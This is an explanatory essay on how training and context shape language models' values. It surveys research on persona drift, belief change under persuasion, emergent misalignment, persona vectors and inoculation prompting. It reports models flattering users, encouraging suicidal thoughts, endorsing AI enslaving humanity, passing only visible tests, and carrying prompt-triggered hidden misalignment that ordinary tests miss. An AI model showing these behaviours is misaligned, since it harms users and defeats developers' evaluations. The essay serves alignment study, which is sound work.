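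The retailer can avoid most of this by keeping addresses in a customer database and never training on them. *Co-LMLM* (2026) applies the same idea to a language model that looks up facts in an external memory. After entries were deleted, the model's performance on questions about the deleted facts was statistically indistinguishable from that of a model that had never had them, and it stayed as useful as before. The retailer would still have to find every other copy of the address. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that tests of a model can't show whether information survives in outside records or will return with a later update.

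## How stable a model's values are under new context and new training

Training leaves lasting traces, which is a problem when developers want to remove knowledge from a model but is what they want when they train values into it. Values here are dispositions that guide choices across many situations, such as a tendency to be honest with customers, whether or not the model experiences anything. A value applies more broadly than the 14-day refund rule, because it should affect the assistant's answers even in situations nobody foresaw. New context can change how a model acts on its values, and new training can change the values themselves.

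### How developers train values in

After pretraining, a model can continue text in the voice of almost any character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers then teach it to play one character, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They fine-tune it on selected conversations, use reinforcement learning based on people's judgments, and train it to follow a written specification of how it should behave. The resulting character can differ from the one the developers wanted, as when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users.

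To find out how a model represents this character, Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, such as a reviewer, a bard and a ghost. For each role, they averaged the model's internal state over its answers to 240 questions. They then computed a direction called the Assistant axis:

axis = average state as the ordinary assistant − average state across the other roles

Characters such as reviewers and consultants lie toward the assistant's end of the axis, while bards and ghosts lie toward the other. The axis is also meaningful in models with only pretraining. When the researchers pushed two such models toward the assistant's end, the models more often completed "My job is to" with supportive work, such as a therapist's. Assistant training therefore seems to build on helpful human characters that the model had already learned in pretraining.

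### Persona drift

A conversation can move a model away from its assistant character without anyone intending it. Lu and colleagues used other models to simulate users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code or writing. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

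The model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written, so this drift doesn't look like a slow, cumulative change. The meaning of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. That message was itself a product of the conversation, but a practical question about code might still bring a drifted model most of the way back.

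Models tended to give harmful answers more often the further they were from the assistant on the axis (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). But a model playing an angel was about as far from the assistant as one playing a demon, and the demon gave more harmful answers, so the axis doesn't measure how good a character is.

Lu and colleagues also limited the drift directly, with a method called activation capping. If the axis has length 1 and the model's position on it falls below a chosen minimum, the method corrects the internal state:

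new state = old state + (minimum − position) × axis

With a minimum of 5, a state at position 3 moves up to 5 and a state at 7 stays at 7. The researchers tested capping on prompts that told a model to adopt a harmful persona. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for similar questions without a persona. Capping cut the harmful answers by nearly 60% in two models, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. This is a large improvement, but a 60% cut from rates like these would still leave more than a quarter of the prompts producing harmful answers.

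### Persuasion and reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task that filled the context, and asked again. In the debate and persuasion tasks, a model discussed a moral dilemma or a safety question with another model. In the reading and research tasks, it read political writings of up to 80,000 words or searched for its own material, and then answered political survey questions. The table shows how often the stated position changed.

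| Model | After debate | After persuasion | After reading | After research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

The models' actions changed too. The researchers gave the models tasks in which each choice implied a position, and GPT-5 switched sides in 40.6% of these tasks after a debate. Stated positions mostly changed in the first few rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

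The debate figures may overstate how much the models' values changed. Each model had to argue a side, and its later answer may have just continued that argument. A model that answers inconsistently would also appear to have changed its mind. GPT-5's change of only 1.7% after research suggests that inconsistency adds little to the figures on the political questions, but it may add more on the dilemmas.

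The reading results are harder to explain away, and they don't seem to depend on particular arguments. In a smaller test, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts. When the researchers hid the 10 to 200 sentences most relevant to each question, the rate was still 83% to 90%. The general slant of a text may therefore work like the persona examples in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, which gradually made a model more likely to answer in character.

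Geng and colleagues measured the changes immediately after each task. Their results don't show whether a change would fade over a longer conversation or whether later messages would reverse it.

### Bad examples in the context

A few examples of bad behavior can also affect a model's answers on unrelated subjects. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit this finding to Afonin and colleagues, who explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context. To test which part of the context mattered, Liu and colleagues presented eight pieces of harmful advice about money or extreme sports either as an assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult, then asked 64 other questions.

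Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers to fewer than 1% of the questions when it was given the advice as documents. When the same advice was presented as an assistant's answers, the rate was 30 points higher for financial advice and 32 points higher for sports advice. The effect remained when the researchers dropped every question related to money, danger, health or crime. On the remaining 35 questions, the rate for financial advice was 28.6% as an assistant's answers and 1.1% as documents.

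The documents became just as harmful when the prompt asked Gemini to continue in their style, which raised the rate from 0% to 68%. So the bad advice affected the model only when the model treated it as behavior to continue. Not every model has this weakness. Grok 4.1 showed a gap of only 11 points for the financial advice, and several other leading models showed none.

### Emergent misalignment from fine-tuning

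Training on a narrow kind of bad behavior can have a similar effect, called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to a Japanese summary, Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. In one answer, it proposed that AI should enslave humanity.

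Harmless training data can also cause some emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced it by training a model to express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that such data imply a different character, and that training on them shifts the model toward that character in general. The effect varies by question, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict a fine-tuned model's score on each question from the internal states the question produced before fine-tuning.

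This looks like the interference in the penguin simulation, where a network trained only on the penguin began to treat other animals as swimmers. If the comparison holds, mixing the bad examples with ordinary ones should prevent most of the damage. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* by mixing insecure code with helpful conversations. The table shows how often GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to general questions, with and without a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string.

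| Insecure code in the training data | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that resembles code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |

Mixing protected the model's answers to ordinary questions, as the theory predicts. But the model also learned to tell the two kinds of situation apart, and it stayed misaligned in contexts that resembled the code. Some of this misalignment remained even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mix. In another experiment, GPT-4o trained on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous fish dishes, gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

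Training on helpful answers afterward helped more. After 10,000 such examples, a model that had trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the code-like prompt, which was still about ten times the rate without it. A developer who tests only with ordinary questions could miss the remaining problem.

### Persona vectors

Developers can look for such changes inside the model with persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector as the difference between a model's average internal state when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, or suppress the trait by subtracting the vector while the model runs.

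The vector for a bad trait can also protect a model during training if the developer adds it to the model's internal state throughout training and removes it afterward. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tried this while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on openly malicious answers. Another model then scored the trained model's answers for malice from 0 to 100. The average was 91.7 after ordinary training and 33.3 after training with the vector.

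They also intervened in the training signal, which determines how the weights change. When they forced the part of the signal along the vector to point away from malice, one pass through the malicious data produced a score of 0.5, compared with 90.0 normally. When they forced it toward malice, training on harmless data raised the score from 0 to 97.7, though the answers also became much less coherent. So changing the signal along this vector can control whether a model acquires the trait. But when they removed that part of the signal, the score still reached 89.6, so the model can also learn malice in other ways.

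### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting does something similar with words. The developer trains the model on prompts that include an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out at deployment. Tan and colleagues illustrate it with a model trained on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. If every training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answers in English when the instruction is absent, but still often uses capitals.

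They also used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code and two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The models rarely gave misaligned answers to general questions but still showed the narrow behavior in the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) reduced four kinds of unwanted behavior, including writing code only to pass the visible test. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used the method in training its production models.

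Inoculation prompting can also be combined with pretraining that shapes a model's values. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* applied it to two models whose pretraining data had been selected to encourage good behavior, and found no measurable interference between the two methods. But suppressing a bad habit doesn't teach a model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected users who stated something false, as they should.

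### Whether smaller errors explain the protection

Russin and colleagues' principle that success in context leaves the weights little to learn offers a simple explanation. A prompt that already makes the model likely to answer in Spanish would leave few errors for training to correct. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) puts a similar idea into a formula. Leaving out a constant, the training signal that favors an answer is

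signal = β × ln(q / p)

Here q is the probability of the answer in the training data, p is the probability the model gives it before training, and β sets the scale. Suppose β is 1 and flattering answers make up 80% of the data. If the model flatters 1% of the time with an ordinary prompt, the signal is ln 80, or 4.4. If an instruction to flatter raises this to 50%, the signal is ln 1.6, or 0.5.

Several results support this explanation. Grant and colleagues found that, before training, the average loss on the malicious answers was 3.70 without an added prompt, 3.36 with prompts that asked for malice and 3.83 with neutral prompts. Only the prompts that asked for malice protected the model well. They lowered the later malice score to 31.6, while neutral prompts left 95% of the malice in place. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, prompts that drew out more of the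 bad behavior before training tended to give better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Tan and colleagues created a suitable prompt by first teaching a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the explicit instruction. A similar prompt for capital letters was weaker.

The same learning rule can account for both methods, even though the persona vector that protected the model raised the loss to 3.97, which seems to contradict the explanation. In the earlier network, which adds a single weight to the contribution of its context, the desired output of 1 can represent showing the bad trait fully.

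| Added during training | First error | Weight after 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 0.65 |
| A prompt that contributes 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| A vector that contributes 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.33 |

The vector overshoots the target, so the error is negative and training pushes the weight away from the trait. On this account, strong steering should also reduce a trait that the model already has, while a prompt that only comes close to the target should not. Grant and colleagues found roughly this when they gave an already malicious model further malicious training. Compared with unprotected training, steering lowered the model's malice score by 61 points, and inoculation prompts lowered it by less than one point. The simple network doesn't fully explain the effect, though, because steering still gave some protection after the researchers removed the training signal along the vector.

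The main rival explanation is conditionalization, in which the model learns to show the trait only when the training prompt is present (Riché and Warncke, 2026, *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*). If this is right, any fixed prompt should give some protection, varying the wording should weaken that protection, and wanted traits should be suppressed too. Riché and Warncke found some support for all three predictions in seven experimental setups. Irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus, sometimes suppressed a trait, but in one setup they made the traits generalize better. Using thousands of different wordings usually restored the wanted trait and brought back some of the unwanted one.

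Conditionalization also predicts that the trait will return with the prompt, and the evidence for this is strong. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked for its name in the answer format used for those details, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The new models gave that name nearly 100% of the time with the prompt and almost never without it. Some also gave it when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

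Two other studies had similar results. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a made-up word marked the training context, and a prompt containing the English word "quarantine" later raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behavior when they put the model's internal state closer to its state during training. This was only a correlation, in one family of models.

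I think both explanations are partly right. The size of the errors affects how much the weights change, and the training prompt affects where the change shows. A vague prompt about unexpected characters would hardly lead a model to name Hitler, so the errors stayed large and the weights had to change a lot. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers that it had written itself under the inoculation prompt, the errors should have been smaller. After this training, the prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. In a test with two other models, this kind of misalignment increased as the training answers became less probable for the model. But training on self-written answers didn't help every model, so small errors don't guarantee less misalignment.

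### From user sessions to the weights

Storing values in a model's weights protects them from any single conversation, because a customer who talks a retailer's assistant into a strange opinion doesn't change its weights. This follows from how models work. It doesn't protect the customer in the current session, who may already have received harmful advice.

Changes to the weights last longer and reach more users than changes made in context, but it is less clear that they affect a wider range of subjects. Bad examples in the context affected more than a quarter of Gemini's answers to unrelated questions, and fine-tuning on insecure code affected about a fifth of GPT-4o's. The models, questions and training material were all different, so we can't tell from these figures which method has broader effects. A fair comparison would give one model the same examples in context and through fine-tuning.

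A company that regularly trains its model on user sessions could remove the protection. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes its assistant every night on the day's conversations, and in 5% of them an angry customer has gradually made it less honest. Researchers have measured most of the steps by which this could cause lasting harm. Long conversations can change a model's answers, Cortex can turn a persona in a prompt into a trained one, and a small share of bad training data can give a model a disposition that ordinary tests miss. It is an inference that drift from real user sessions would pass through all these steps.

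How much the assistant's weights change should depend on how the retailer trains it. If the retailer trains on whole conversations, the customer's arguments remain in the context and already explain part of the assistant's behavior, much as an inoculation prompt does. Context distillation would instead train the assistant to give the altered answers without the arguments, so more of the drift should end up in the weights. This is also an inference, but the retailer could test it by training one copy of the assistant each way and asking both the same questions about honesty. Some of the questions should resemble the angry conversations, where a hidden change would be most likely to show.
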